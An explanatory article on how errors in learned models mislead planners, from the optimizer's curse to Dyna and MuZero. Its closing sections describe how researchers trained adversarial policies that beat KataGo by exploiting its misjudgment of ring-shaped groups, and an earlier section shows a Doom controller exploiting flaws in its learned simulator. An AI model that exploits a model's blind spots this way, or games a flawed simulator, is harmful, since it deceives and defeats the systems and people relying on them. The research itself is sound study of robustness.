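# How errors in learned reward models and subgoal generators mislead planners

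## Planning with learned estimates, and how errors enter

In artificial intelligence and robotics, a planner is a procedure that compares possible courses of action before taking any of them. It predicts where each one leads, scores the results, and chooses the course with the best score. Car route finders and chess programs are planners. Many planners now rely on predictions and scores learned from data, and because data never cover everything, some of those estimates are wrong.

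Suppose a family asks a trip-planning app for a day at a lake. The app's first suggestion is a lake with five good reviews, but the owner of the campsite there wrote four of them, and the water is green with algae. The app lists a lovely reservoir near the bottom, whose only reviewer went there in a storm. The app also breaks each drive into legs. One leg ends on the far shore of a fjord, at a landing that no ferry has served since September. Another ends at a filling station on a toll motorway. The family can easily reach it, but the next exit is 60 kilometres in the wrong direction.

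The app overrates one destination, underrates another, and suggests two bad waypoints, one unreachable and one reachable but harmful. Planners that learn their estimates make the same four errors.

### The parts of a planner

A *state* describes the situation at one moment (where the car is, how much fuel it has). An *action* is something the planner can do in that state, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. A *transition model* predicts the next state from a state and an action; people often call a learned one a *world model*. A *reward model* is a learned function that estimates how good a state, an action or an answer is, as the reviews do for the lakes. A *value function* estimates the total reward still to come from a state, or the distance left to the goal. A *scorer* is any learned function that ranks a planner's candidates.

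For long tasks, planners often search over intermediate states, called *subgoals*, because searching over single actions would take too long. A learned model called a *subgoal generator* proposes the subgoals, and a *low-level policy* then chooses the actions that lead from one subgoal to the next.

Overrating and underrating come mostly from the reward model or the value function, but the transition model can also cause them. If it predicts a dry road where the river has flooded, even a perfect score for the predicted arrival is misleading, because the traveller won't arrive. Unreachable waypoints come from the subgoal generator, and which waypoints are reachable depends on who is travelling. A generator that learned from hikers will keep proposing footpaths over ridges, which a car can't use. Considering these proposals leaves the planner less time for the rest of the search. A harmful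 waypoint usually takes two errors, one by the generator that proposes it and one by the value function that fails to give it a low score. In the worst case, the waypoint is a *dead end*, a state from which no route leads to the final goal.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual way of planning with a learned transition model, which is to learn an approximate model of the environment from data and then use it to plan a sequence of actions. It warns that inaccuracies in the model are "particularly problematic when used within an optimization process". A wrong prediction about a sequence the planner never considers has no effect on the plan. But the planner searches for the sequence with the best predicted result, so it can choose one because an error makes it look good. When the error is in the transition model, researchers call this model exploitation, which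 *RENEW* (2026) describes as the central vulnerability of this kind of learning.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if each option's estimated value is right on average, the option with the highest estimate will, on average, be worth less than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed this for decision analysis, the practice of ranking business or policy options by estimated value. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and choosing the highest favors those that are too high.

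The effect is easiest to see when all the options are worth exactly zero and each score is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 3 scores then overestimates its option's value by 0.85 on average, the best of 10 by 1.54, the best of 100 by about 2.51 and the best of 1,000 by about 3.24. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only about doubles the overestimate. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the expected maximum of n such draws, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which matches these figures to within 0.01.

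*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves this roughly as follows, without assuming a bell curve. Call the top-scored option A and the truly best option B. A's score is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's score exceeds A's value by at least as much as B's score exceeds B's value. B's difference averages zero, because B is the best option whatever the scores turn out to be. A's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

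The curse is worst when the options have equal true values. When those values are further apart, noise has less effect on which option scores highest. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction* to their paper, give figures for three evenly spaced options. With a gap of one standard deviation of the noise, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 on average (the original paper printed 0.22 because of a faulty simulation), and the best option gets the top score 73% of the time. With a gap of three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Shared errors also weaken the curse, because a wrong assumption that raises every score by the same amount gives no option an advantage.

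The same thing happens in auctions. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00 in which the winning bid averaged $10.01.

### Disappointment and harm

An inflated score does not necessarily lead to a bad decision. *Disappointment* is the gap between the chosen option's score and its true value. *Harm* occurs when the planner uses the scores and ends up with less than it would have had by keeping to a plan it already had. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, makes a similar distinction between the winner's overestimate and regret (the value lost by not picking the best option), and shows that the best correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker cares about.

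Suppose 100 options have true values that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each option's score adds independent noise of the same size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the standard formula for estimating an option's true value from its score. The score's distance from the average is multiplied by Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(noise)), which here is one half. The top score averages about 3.55, so the option with that score has an expected true value of about 1.77, compared with zero for a random pick. Although its score is twice as high as it should be on average, that option is still the best choice available, because the correction shrinks every score by the same factor and preserves their order.

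Errors do harm only when they are larger for some options than for others, or when they are biased in the same direction for a certain kind of option. Suppose a planner has one familiar plan, worth 10 and scored exactly right, and 99 unfamiliar plans, all worth 0, whose scores have errors with a standard deviation of 5. The highest score among the 99 is about 12.5 on average (2.5 standard deviations). About nine times in ten, at least one of them scores above 10 and the planner chooses a worthless plan. Its average result is therefore about 1. Choosing at random from all 100 plans would average only 0.1, so the scores carry some information, but a planner that considered only the familiar plan would get 10. If the familiar plan's score were just as noisy, the planner would choose that plan more often, about one time in three, because its score would sometimes be too high as well.

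*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives a starker example. One action succeeds 99% of the time, and the data contain 10,000 trials of it. Another 999 actions each succeed 1% of the time, and the data contain one trial of each. Almost certainly, at least one of these bad actions succeeded on its only trial, so its average is 100%, while the good action's is about 99%. A planner that chooses the action with the highest average therefore picks a bad one nearly every time.

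These examples assume that the estimates are right on average. Systematic errors are worse, and whether more search helps then depends on how the errors are distributed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) compares two cases of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the first, values and errors both follow bell curves, and the values vary more. Raising the score then keeps raising the true value, although the score becomes less and less useful for ranking the very top options. In the second, huge errors are far more common than huge true values and tend to occur on poor options, so the true value falls towards its minimum as the score rises. Learned scorers are prone to the second kind of failure when a search leaves the range of their training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses this as "extremal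 Goodhart", in which strong optimization reaches cases where the score no longer tracks the goal.

A planner's success also depends on which of its model's predictions are wrong. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) used a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal while irrelevant objects move around. They gave one transition model noise on the irrelevant details and another noise mainly on variables that decide the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key. The two models' total prediction errors differed by 1%, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time with the first and 37% with the second. Across 55 models, success correlated only weakly with total error (rank correlation −0.25) but strongly with error on the relevant variables (−0.84). The designers of this toy world knew which variables were relevant. In a real problem,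 relevance would have to be estimated, and Wang, Fan and Huang reported a negative result when they tried to estimate it from a learned model.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) studied value errors in a full-sized system, DQN, a neural network that learned to play Atari games by estimating the value of each joystick action. Overestimating every value by the same amount would not have changed DQN's choices, but its errors differed from state to state. On two games where the overestimates became extreme, scores fell just as the overestimates set in. The remedy was to choose the action with one set of network weights and value it with another, so that an overestimate by the first set no longer inflated the result. This brought the values closer to the truth and raised scores on several games, which is fairly direct evidence that the overestimates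 had been doing harm.

### Why overrating and underrating differ

Buckman and colleagues prove a bound on how much a planner can lose by trusting its scores. The bound has two parts. The first is small as long as at least one good option has a score not far below its true value. The second is the largest overestimate of any option. In the worked example, the good plan was scored without error, but the planner could still be misled because each of the 99 other plans had a chance of being overestimated. Underestimates cause a large loss only if they affect every good option, while overestimating a single bad option is enough to cause one.

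DQN and similar algorithms update a state's value from the highest estimate at the next state. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) notes that overestimates therefore tend to spread to the values of earlier states, while underestimates tend not to.

Over a longer run, though, underrating can be harder to correct. The family drives to the overrated lake, sees the algae and leaves a review, which improves the app's estimate. Nobody drives to the reservoir, so its one bad review stands for years. More generally, a planner tends to pursue overrated options, and trying them produces the data needed to correct their estimates, but the planner drops underrated options early and seldom has a reason to go back to them.

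That correction requires trying the option in the real world. A planner that searches inside a learned model, without real outcomes, can choose the same overrated option repeatedly and never discover the error. The losses from some trials also outweigh what the planner learns, and a planner that reaches a dead end cannot try again.

*Pessimism* means scoring uncertain options lower so that the planner avoids them. An *ensemble* is a group of models that perform the same task, and their disagreement about an option serves as a sign of uncertainty. Pessimistic methods often use this disagreement to set the size of the penalty, although Buckman and colleagues remark that this use of ensembles lacks a good theoretical basis.

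In the worked example, a pessimistic planner subtracts two standard deviations from every score. This lowers each unfamiliar plan's score by 10 points, leaves the familiar plan's score unchanged, and cuts the chance of a wrong pick from about 90% to about 0.3%. However, the penalty has to vary with the uncertainty, because subtracting 10 points from all hundred plans would leave their ranking unchanged. Buckman and colleagues make the same point about what they call blind pessimism.

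The penalty also makes the planner underrate good plans more often. Suppose one of the 99 unfamiliar plans is truly worth 15. After the penalty, its score averages 5, and it beats the familiar plan only about one time in six. The rest of the time, the planner chooses the familiar plan, worth 10, and gathers no data that would reveal the mistake. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, describes this trade-off. A planner that stays within its training data misses any improvement outside it, while one that explores to learn more will sometimes fail on the road.

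## Plans that work only inside a learned simulator

A planner can practice entirely inside a learned transition model before acting in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) tried this in *World Models* with a scenario from the video game Doom, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

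Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One neural network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player dies, from the current ones and the player's action. Feeding the second network its own predictions produces a playable imitation of the game. They then searched for a controller, a policy with only 1,088 adjustable numbers, by testing many variants inside the imitation and favouring those that survived longest. This is still planning, although the search compares whole policies rather than single moves.

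In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing or made a fireball vanish as it began to form. No such moves exist in Doom. The controller also received the second network's internal memory as an input, which made these tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the imitation less predictable. The second network gives probabilities for several possible next frames, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the program samples among them. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each controller 100 times in the real game.

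| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random moves average 210 in the real game, so the two controllers that looked almost perfect in the imitation did slightly worse than random. At 0.10, the monsters in the imitation never fired whatever the controller did, so it hardly needed a trick. Nearly every policy got a top score, which left the search with nothing to learn from. At 1.15, the imitation was harder than the real game, the tricks stopped working reliably, and what the controller learned carried over to the real game. Its average score there beat the best score on the public leaderboard (820), although results varied widely from game to game.

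Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by playing the real game. If they had chosen by score in the learned simulator, they would have picked 0.10, the lowest-scoring of the five in the real game.

### How an impossible state passes on its value

Wrong predictions can also corrupt the value function, which then misleads the agent in real states. This happens in Dyna, a design Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. A Dyna agent acts in the real world and updates its values after each step. Between steps, it takes a state it has visited, uses its transition model to predict where an action would lead, and updates its values as if that had happened. If the predictions are good, the agent needs less real experience.

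Each update moves the value of an action towards a target, which is the immediate reward plus γ times the highest value at the next state. The discount γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2020) introduces a grid called Borderworld to show how an error spreads through these updates. Reaching the goal in the middle gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. The agent can never enter the border cells around the edge, but its model predicts that it can. The model is otherwise perfect. A neural network could easily learn this error on its own, since "going west moves you one cell to the left" is true almost everywhere. Every value starts at 1 so that places the agent hasn't visited look attractive.

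Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent remembers a cell beside the western border.

1. The model predicts that going west from there leads into a border cell.
2. That border cell still has its starting value of 1, because the agent has never been there and never can be.
3. The target for going west is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the update pulls the action's value towards it.
4. The next cell inland now has a neighbour that seems to be worth 0.9, so its own value moves towards 0.81, and the error continues inland from there.

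A cell ten steps from the goal has a true value of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, so the border looks like the better destination. The agent walks there and pushes against it. Each bump in the real environment lowers the value of going west, and the next planning update raises it again.

Over 250,000 steps on a 42 × 42 grid, three versions of Dyna that update real states from predicted ones improved slightly and then got stuck. Two other versions did well. These run the model backwards, rather than adding a learned check on whether a predicted state is reachable, as some remedies do. They start from a real state, predict a state that could have come before it, and update the predicted state's value from the real one's. If the predicted state is impossible, its value may be wrong, but the agent will never reach that state and act on the error.

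Borderworld was designed to produce the failure, so Aminmansour and colleagues repeated the test on three standard tasks, with random starting values and models learned from 100,000 real steps. On two of the tasks, the same three versions did worse than an agent with no model, so planning hurt their performance. On the third, balancing a pole, two of the three did better than that agent. Training the model further on new experience did not remove the problem. Such training is least likely to help with underrated actions, since the agent seldom tries them.

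### Reversed rankings and the safe horizon

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) uses policy rankings to study how accurate a model must be to rule out such failures. It defines a model as exploitable if there are two policies such that the first is better in reality but the second is better under the model. In Doom, dodging fireballs is the first policy and extinguishing them is the second.

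They prove that reversals of this kind are essentially unavoidable when a planner can choose from a large, continuous set of policies. A policy here is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state, and its value changes smoothly as those probabilities change. At any given policy, one direction raises the real value fastest, and one direction raises the value under the model fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change to the policy raises the real value and lowers the value under the model. Making that change gives one policy, and making the opposite change gives another. The first has the higher real value but the lower value under the model.

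A model avoids reversing any pair of policies only if the two directions agree at every policy, in which case it ranks all policies in their true order. Apart from trivial cases in which all policies are equally good, any model with an imperfect ranking therefore reverses at least one pair. This holds even if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. The same argument applies to an exact simulator with a faulty reward. For a finite list of policies, nobody has yet found a general condition for when a model can avoid reversals.

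A reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount, though. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore add a tolerance ε, and count a reversal only if reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. They then work out how far ahead a planner can look before such a reversal becomes possible. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. The model error δ is the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any set of next states. It runs from 0 for a perfect model to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the longest safe horizon is

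H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a tolerance of 1, which is the full reward for one step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. Reducing the model error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, lengthens the allowed effective horizon only about ninefold, from 11 steps to 101.

The square root arises because errors compound. Over h steps, the chance of at least one prediction error is up to about h × δ, and a single error can lose up to h steps of reward, so the possible loss grows roughly as h² × δ.

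The formula can't be improved without further assumptions, because a two-state example meets it exactly. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other is a dead end that gives none. From the first state, action A always stays there and action B leads to the dead end with probability δ, but the model has the two actions swapped. With δ at 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, always choosing A has a true value of 11 and always choosing B has a true value of 10, while the model predicts 10 for A and 11 for B.

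In that world, the error occurs where it does the most damage and recurs at every step. A worst-case bound is a poor guide to the plans a planner will typically choose with an ordinary model. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the bound with actual reversals in a three-state problem with an effective horizon of 10, using policies with a single adjustable probability. For one pair of transition models, the largest reversal was 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. For another, it was 4.35, against a bound of 8.52, even though the second pair was closer together by the measure δ (0.64 against 0.81). In a third case, the model was a copy of reality with every probability moved 30% of the way towards a uniform distribution. There were no reversals, although the bound was 5.58.

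The problem is clearer in mazes, where every move has one definite result. A model that is certain of the wrong result for a single move has the maximum error of 1, so its safe horizon is two steps, even if that move is in a corner that no sensible route visits. As in the key-and-door world of Wang and colleagues, the location of an error can matter more than its size, and δ does not measure location.

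### Short rollouts, and a case for long ones

One defence against compounding errors is to stop the simulation early. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method called MBPO that does this. MBPO picks states the agent has actually visited, at any stage of the task, and runs the model forward only a few steps from each, instead of simulating whole tasks from the beginning. The policy then learns from the many short simulations, called rollouts.

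If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 5-step rollout stays correct 95% of the time and a 500-step rollout less than 1% of the time. MBPO starts its short rollouts from real states throughout a long task, so the policy still practices the late stages. It also trains an ensemble of models and picks one at random for each step, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on a quirk of any single model.

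Janner and colleagues first derived a guarantee on real performance that was strongest for rollouts of zero steps, which meant not using the model at all. The guarantee assumed the worst about the model's error on a policy that had changed since the data were collected. When they measured this error, it grew as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had more training data. With the measured rate in the formula, the guarantee was strongest for rollouts of more than zero steps, as long as the model was accurate enough. In their experiments, MBPO learned from less real experience than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that in practice the training mix often contains 5 to 20 times as many simulated steps as real ones, with the real steps included to limit the effect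 of the model's errors.

When a rollout stops, however, the agent has to estimate the remaining reward with its value function. With a discount of 0.99 per step, that estimate gets a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 steps, and less than 0.01 after 512 steps. Shortening the rollout therefore reduces the planner's exposure to errors in the transition model but increases its exposure to errors in the value function.

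Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, found that the second kind of error can be the worse one. They studied *offline* learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try anything out. Their method, NEUBAY, does not penalize unfamiliar actions. Without that penalty, short rollouts led to severe overestimates and failure, while rollouts of 64 to 512 steps worked. NEUBAY trains an ensemble of models and ends a rollout when their disagreement passes a threshold, so rollouts can run longer when they stay in familiar states. Across 33 datasets, it roughly matched the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on 7.

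### Penalties for unfamiliar states, and what they cost

Most offline methods rely on pessimism. *RENEW* describes two well-known ones from 2020. MOPO lowers the predicted return of a plan according to how much an ensemble of models disagrees about it, so its planner can still enter an uncertain region if the predicted reward outweighs the penalty. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, MOReL replaces the model's prediction with an absorbing state, an artificial dead end that stops the rollout, so its planner can't gain anything by going there.

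Both depend on the ensemble disagreeing where its predictions are wrong. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, checked this for an ensemble of value functions on a task in which a simulated dog learns to run. Runs with more disagreement usually had lower returns (rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93) and tended to have larger value errors (0.46 to 0.68). Disagreement was a useful warning sign on that task, but penalizing it had mixed effects across their wider set of tasks. The penalty lowered average performance in all three groups of tasks when added to one existing planner, and raised it slightly in two of the three when added to another.

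An ensemble also can't reveal an error that all its members share. If every model has learned in open cells that going west moves the agent left, they may all predict the same impossible step into Borderworld's border.

Even with good uncertainty estimates, pessimism can make a planner pass over good unfamiliar options. Ni and colleagues tested this in a small example with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and all the recorded data come from it. Disagreement within an ensemble trained on these data was about ten times as large for the second machine as for the first. With a large enough penalty on disagreement, the player chose the first machine on all 100 turns, however good the second one was. A player without the penalty tried the second machine briefly and then settled on the better of the two. It earned slightly less than the penalized player when the second machine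 was worse, and much more when the second machine was better.

On realistic tasks, NEUBAY did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, which fits the slot-machine result. Staying close to the data hurts a planner much more when the data contain few good actions to choose from than when they come from an expert.

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than its pattern. They prove that a mild penalty can generalize worse than a heavy one if the mild one is uneven across equivalent situations. If a robot arm's data include only reaches to the left, a penalty on unfamiliar states falls on reaches to the right, although the task is the same on both sides. Giving mirror-image reaches the same value can remove this handicap while keeping the pessimism.

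### Repairing the model with human judgments

*RENEW* introduces a method that tries to correct a transition model's errors rather than just avoid the regions where they occur. The method collects no new data from the real environment. A person compares two short pieces of simulated behaviour and says which is more physically realistic. Training then adjusts the model to give the preferred piece a higher probability.

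People comparing simulated routes have to be asked which one is more realistic. In a maze, one simulated route might reach the goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while another might take seven steps along the corridors. Someone asked which route is better could well choose the first, and that label would reinforce the simulator's error. To reduce the number of labels needed, the method asks mostly about places where the models in an ensemble disagree.

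With 1,600 labels, the share of moves that the model predicted correctly rose from 87.6% to 97.2% in 10 × 10 mazes and from 87.9% to 94.9% in 20 × 20 mazes. When the questions were about randomly chosen places, the share reached 93.2% in both sizes. Training a model from scratch on preferences, however, took about a million labels to reach accuracy comparable to what 1,000 recorded real moves provide.

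A program that knew the true rules supplied the labels in these tests, so the effect of human mistakes remains untested. The maze results also measure the model's accuracy, not the success of a planner that uses it. If the remaining errors in the 20 × 20 mazes were scattered at random, the model would predict a ten-move route correctly from start to finish about 59% of the time, up from 28% before the repair. A planner looking for shortcuts would do worse, because its search will find the walls that the model wrongly treats as open.

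### Searching close to familiar behaviour

MuZero, a program that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, has a further safeguard in its *policy prior*, which its designers included for another reason. MuZero learns its own transition model and uses it to search through possible sequences of moves. The model predicts only the rewards, values and likely moves that the search needs, not what the board or screen will look like. The policy prior is a separate network that suggests promising moves based on earlier play. The search gives each move a bonus proportional to the probability the prior assigns it, and the bonus shrinks as the search returns to that move.

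He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero on two small control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the learned model's reward predictions with the true rewards. For the agent's usual behaviour, predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew with each further step. The errors were also larger for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. On the two control tasks, models from early in training made inaccurate predictions about the better policies the agent learned later. A deeper search with such a model would not have found those policies, because the model did not predict high rewards for them.

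He and colleagues next removed the prior's guidance, so that the search treated all moves alike, and replaced the value network with random simulated play to isolate the model's contribution. In Cart Pole, unguided search with the learned model worked somewhat, but far less well than with the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. When they restored the prior, searching with the learned model improved on the prior's choices in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than searching with the true rules did. In Breakout it brought no improvement.

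Measurements in Cart Pole help explain this. The prior kept the search close to familiar moves, and the model's errors were smaller along the sequences the search examined. The prior was meant to save search time, but it also works as a mild form of pessimism. It shares pessimism's drawback, since the search is less likely to choose an unfamiliar policy when the prior gives it low probability and the model predicts its results poorly.

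Dream-MPC, Spieler and Behnke's planner for simulated robots, is designed to stay close to familiar behaviour. It takes five action sequences from a learned policy, adjusts each slightly to raise its predicted return, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted with actual returns on a task in which a two-part pendulum must swing upright, using ten test episodes for each of three training runs, and the differences were quite small. They credit the short prediction horizon, and suggest that replanning at every step helps to compensate for the model's errors. The small amount of search probably helps too. In this version, Dream-MPC evaluates the model 75 times per decision, while an older planner they tested evaluates it 120,000 times, which leaves far more room for the optimizer's curse.

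That was a single task, and Spieler and Behnke caution that models for other tasks may be less accurate. The gap is also measured only on plans that the agent carried out, so a small gap doesn't rule out that the value function underrates other good plans.

The running-dog task shows that such underrating can happen. Spieler and Behnke took a value function from an agent trained without planning and used it to evaluate runs by a much stronger policy. It gave every run nearly the same low value, regardless of the run's return. A value function from an agent trained with a planner that sampled hundreds of action sequences at each step also underestimated those runs, but by much less. This is probably because the wider search had led that agent to try more of the good actions.

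## Game programs that search deeper with a faulty evaluation

A program that plays a board game doesn't need a learned simulator, because the rules determine exactly which position follows each move. It therefore can't plan an impossible step like the one into Borderworld's border. But no program can follow every line of play to the end of a game of Go, so it has to stop early and estimate who is winning, and that estimate can be wrong.

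### Monte Carlo tree search

Most strong Go programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. For each position, a neural network estimates the chance of winning (the value) and how promising each move is (the policy prior). Each addition to the tree counts as one *visit* and takes three steps.

1. The program walks down the tree from the current position. At each position it picks the move with the highest sum of average value so far and an exploration bonus. On the opponent's turns, it picks the move that looks best for the opponent.
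2. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds it, and the network estimates its value. If the game has ended there, the program uses the true result instead.
3. The program includes the new value in the average of every position along the path.

Once the program has used all its visits, it usually plays the move it visited most. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the bonus in the Go program AlphaGo Zero as c × P × √N / (1 + n), where P is the move's prior, n is the number of visits to that move, N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant.

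Suppose two moves have equal priors and the exploration constant c is 1. The network scores every position after the sound move at 0.60 and every position after the losing move at 0.95. The sound move gets about 11 of the first 100 visits and about 140 of the first 10,000, so nearly all the extra visits go to the losing move.

Those visits may eventually find the opponent's winning reply, but the losing move's average will still include thousands of wrong estimates. If every later visit returned 0.05, it would take about 6,300 more visits to bring the average below 0.60. The search may also take a long time to find the reply, because the network that overrates the losing move probably underrates the reply that refutes it, and underrated replies get few visits.

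### Exact look-ahead that lowered Atari scores

*Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) tested whether exact look-ahead would improve agents that had learned to play Atari games without it. The agents used Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and already had superhuman scores. The program used an exact emulator to try every sequence of actions up to a set length, which was at most four. It added the rewards along each sequence to the value function's estimate for the final state, then took the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

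In many games, the agents scored lower with this search than without it, and sometimes no better than random play. The drop was largest when they looked only one step ahead. With longer sequences, more of each total came from exact rewards and less from the value function.

In one frame of Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, the ball was falling and the paddle needed to go left. The agent's values for the current frame were highest for moving left, but when it searched one step ahead, it chose right. It was about to lose the ball, so the low value it gave to the state after moving left was reasonable. It had rarely seen the states that follow the other actions, and it valued them too highly.

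The one-step search chose the same action as the trained agent in only 18% of states in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite. The value function's errors were also larger for actions the agent would not have chosen, by a factor of about 1.5 in Breakout and 2 in Frostbite.

The optimizer's curse then favours the unfamiliar actions. In a game with four actions, a search two steps deep compares 16 sequences, 4 of which begin with the agent's preferred action. If all 16 are equally good, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for these 4 familiar sequences and 2 for the other 12, the best score among the 4 is too high by about 1.0 on average, and the best among the 12 by about 3.3. The unfamiliar actions therefore get an undeserved lead of about 2.2. With 18 actions, the lead is about 3.9. Frostbite, which has 18 actions, had the largest drop in score.

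Hallak and colleagues subtract an estimate of this lead from every sequence that doesn't start with the agent's preferred action. For A actions and a search d steps deep, the penalty is approximately

γ^d × [√(2 ln A) × (σₑ√d − σₒ√(d − 1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2]

where σₒ is the size of the value errors after the preferred action, σₑ is their size after other actions, and γ is the discount. The program can't measure these errors directly. It estimates them from how much an action's value changes when the search looks one step ahead, a quantity called the Bellman error. The penalty is a form of pessimism, but it needs no ensemble.

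With the penalty, scores rose at each extra step of depth. At four steps they were often more than double the original agent's, and in BeamRider they were about five times as high. Asteroids was the only game where plain search did equally well. Hallak and colleagues tried several values for a constant that multiplies the penalty, so some of the gain may come from that tuning.

Agents that trained with the search from the start did not need the penalty, because their value functions learned from the states that the search led them to. After two days of training, a four-step version of DQN scored 17,929 in Asteroids, against 2,093 for a one-step version. In Breakout, the four-step version scored 620 and the one-step version 385, although a three-step version did worse than a two-step version.

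### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo is stronger than any human when its search uses more than 128 visits per move.

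Researchers trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the copy's replies.

The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass in turn. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by luring it into passing too early. After KataGo's last move, the network put its chance of winning above 99.5%, while its true rate was about 1%. A little search corrected this error, because the opponent's pass is only one move ahead and ends the game, at which point the rules give the exact score. The attacker's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits per move. An improved attacker that simulated KataGo's search still won 88% of games at 8 visits, but it also failed at 32.

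Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which found a different weakness involving the *cyclic group*, a ring of connected stones. The attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo forms the ring by surrounding it. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it.

In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The attacker began closing in at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. In a typical loss, its estimate stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture.

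The ring seems to cause the misjudgment. In one position, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring without changing the best moves or whether any group was safe, yet the evaluations of many versions of KataGo changed greatly. KataGo's creator, David Wu, has suggested that the network estimates a group's safety using a local rule that fails on larger groups.

The attacker ranked as a novice in more than 2,300 public games on an online server, yet it won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, a search that takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

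### How far more search helped

Wang and colleagues also took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of this attacker and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. It found a winning move in two positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

The attacker then trained against opponents that searched more, and its traps became deeper. The average number of moves between KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture and the capture itself grew from 6.4 to 8.4. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move every time when it searched with one billion visits.

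With 200 legal moves in each position, there are 1.6 billion sequences of four moves, so a billion visits cannot cover them all. To see eight moves ahead, the search has to skip nearly every sequence, and what it skips depends on the network that misjudges the ring. More search therefore corrects an evaluation error only if the refutation is shallow enough to reach and the network's estimates let the search explore it. Otherwise, the program plays the move that the faulty evaluation favors.

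### Training against the trap

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-picked ring positions. Over the following months, the attacker's win rate fell almost to zero. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the defended version, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

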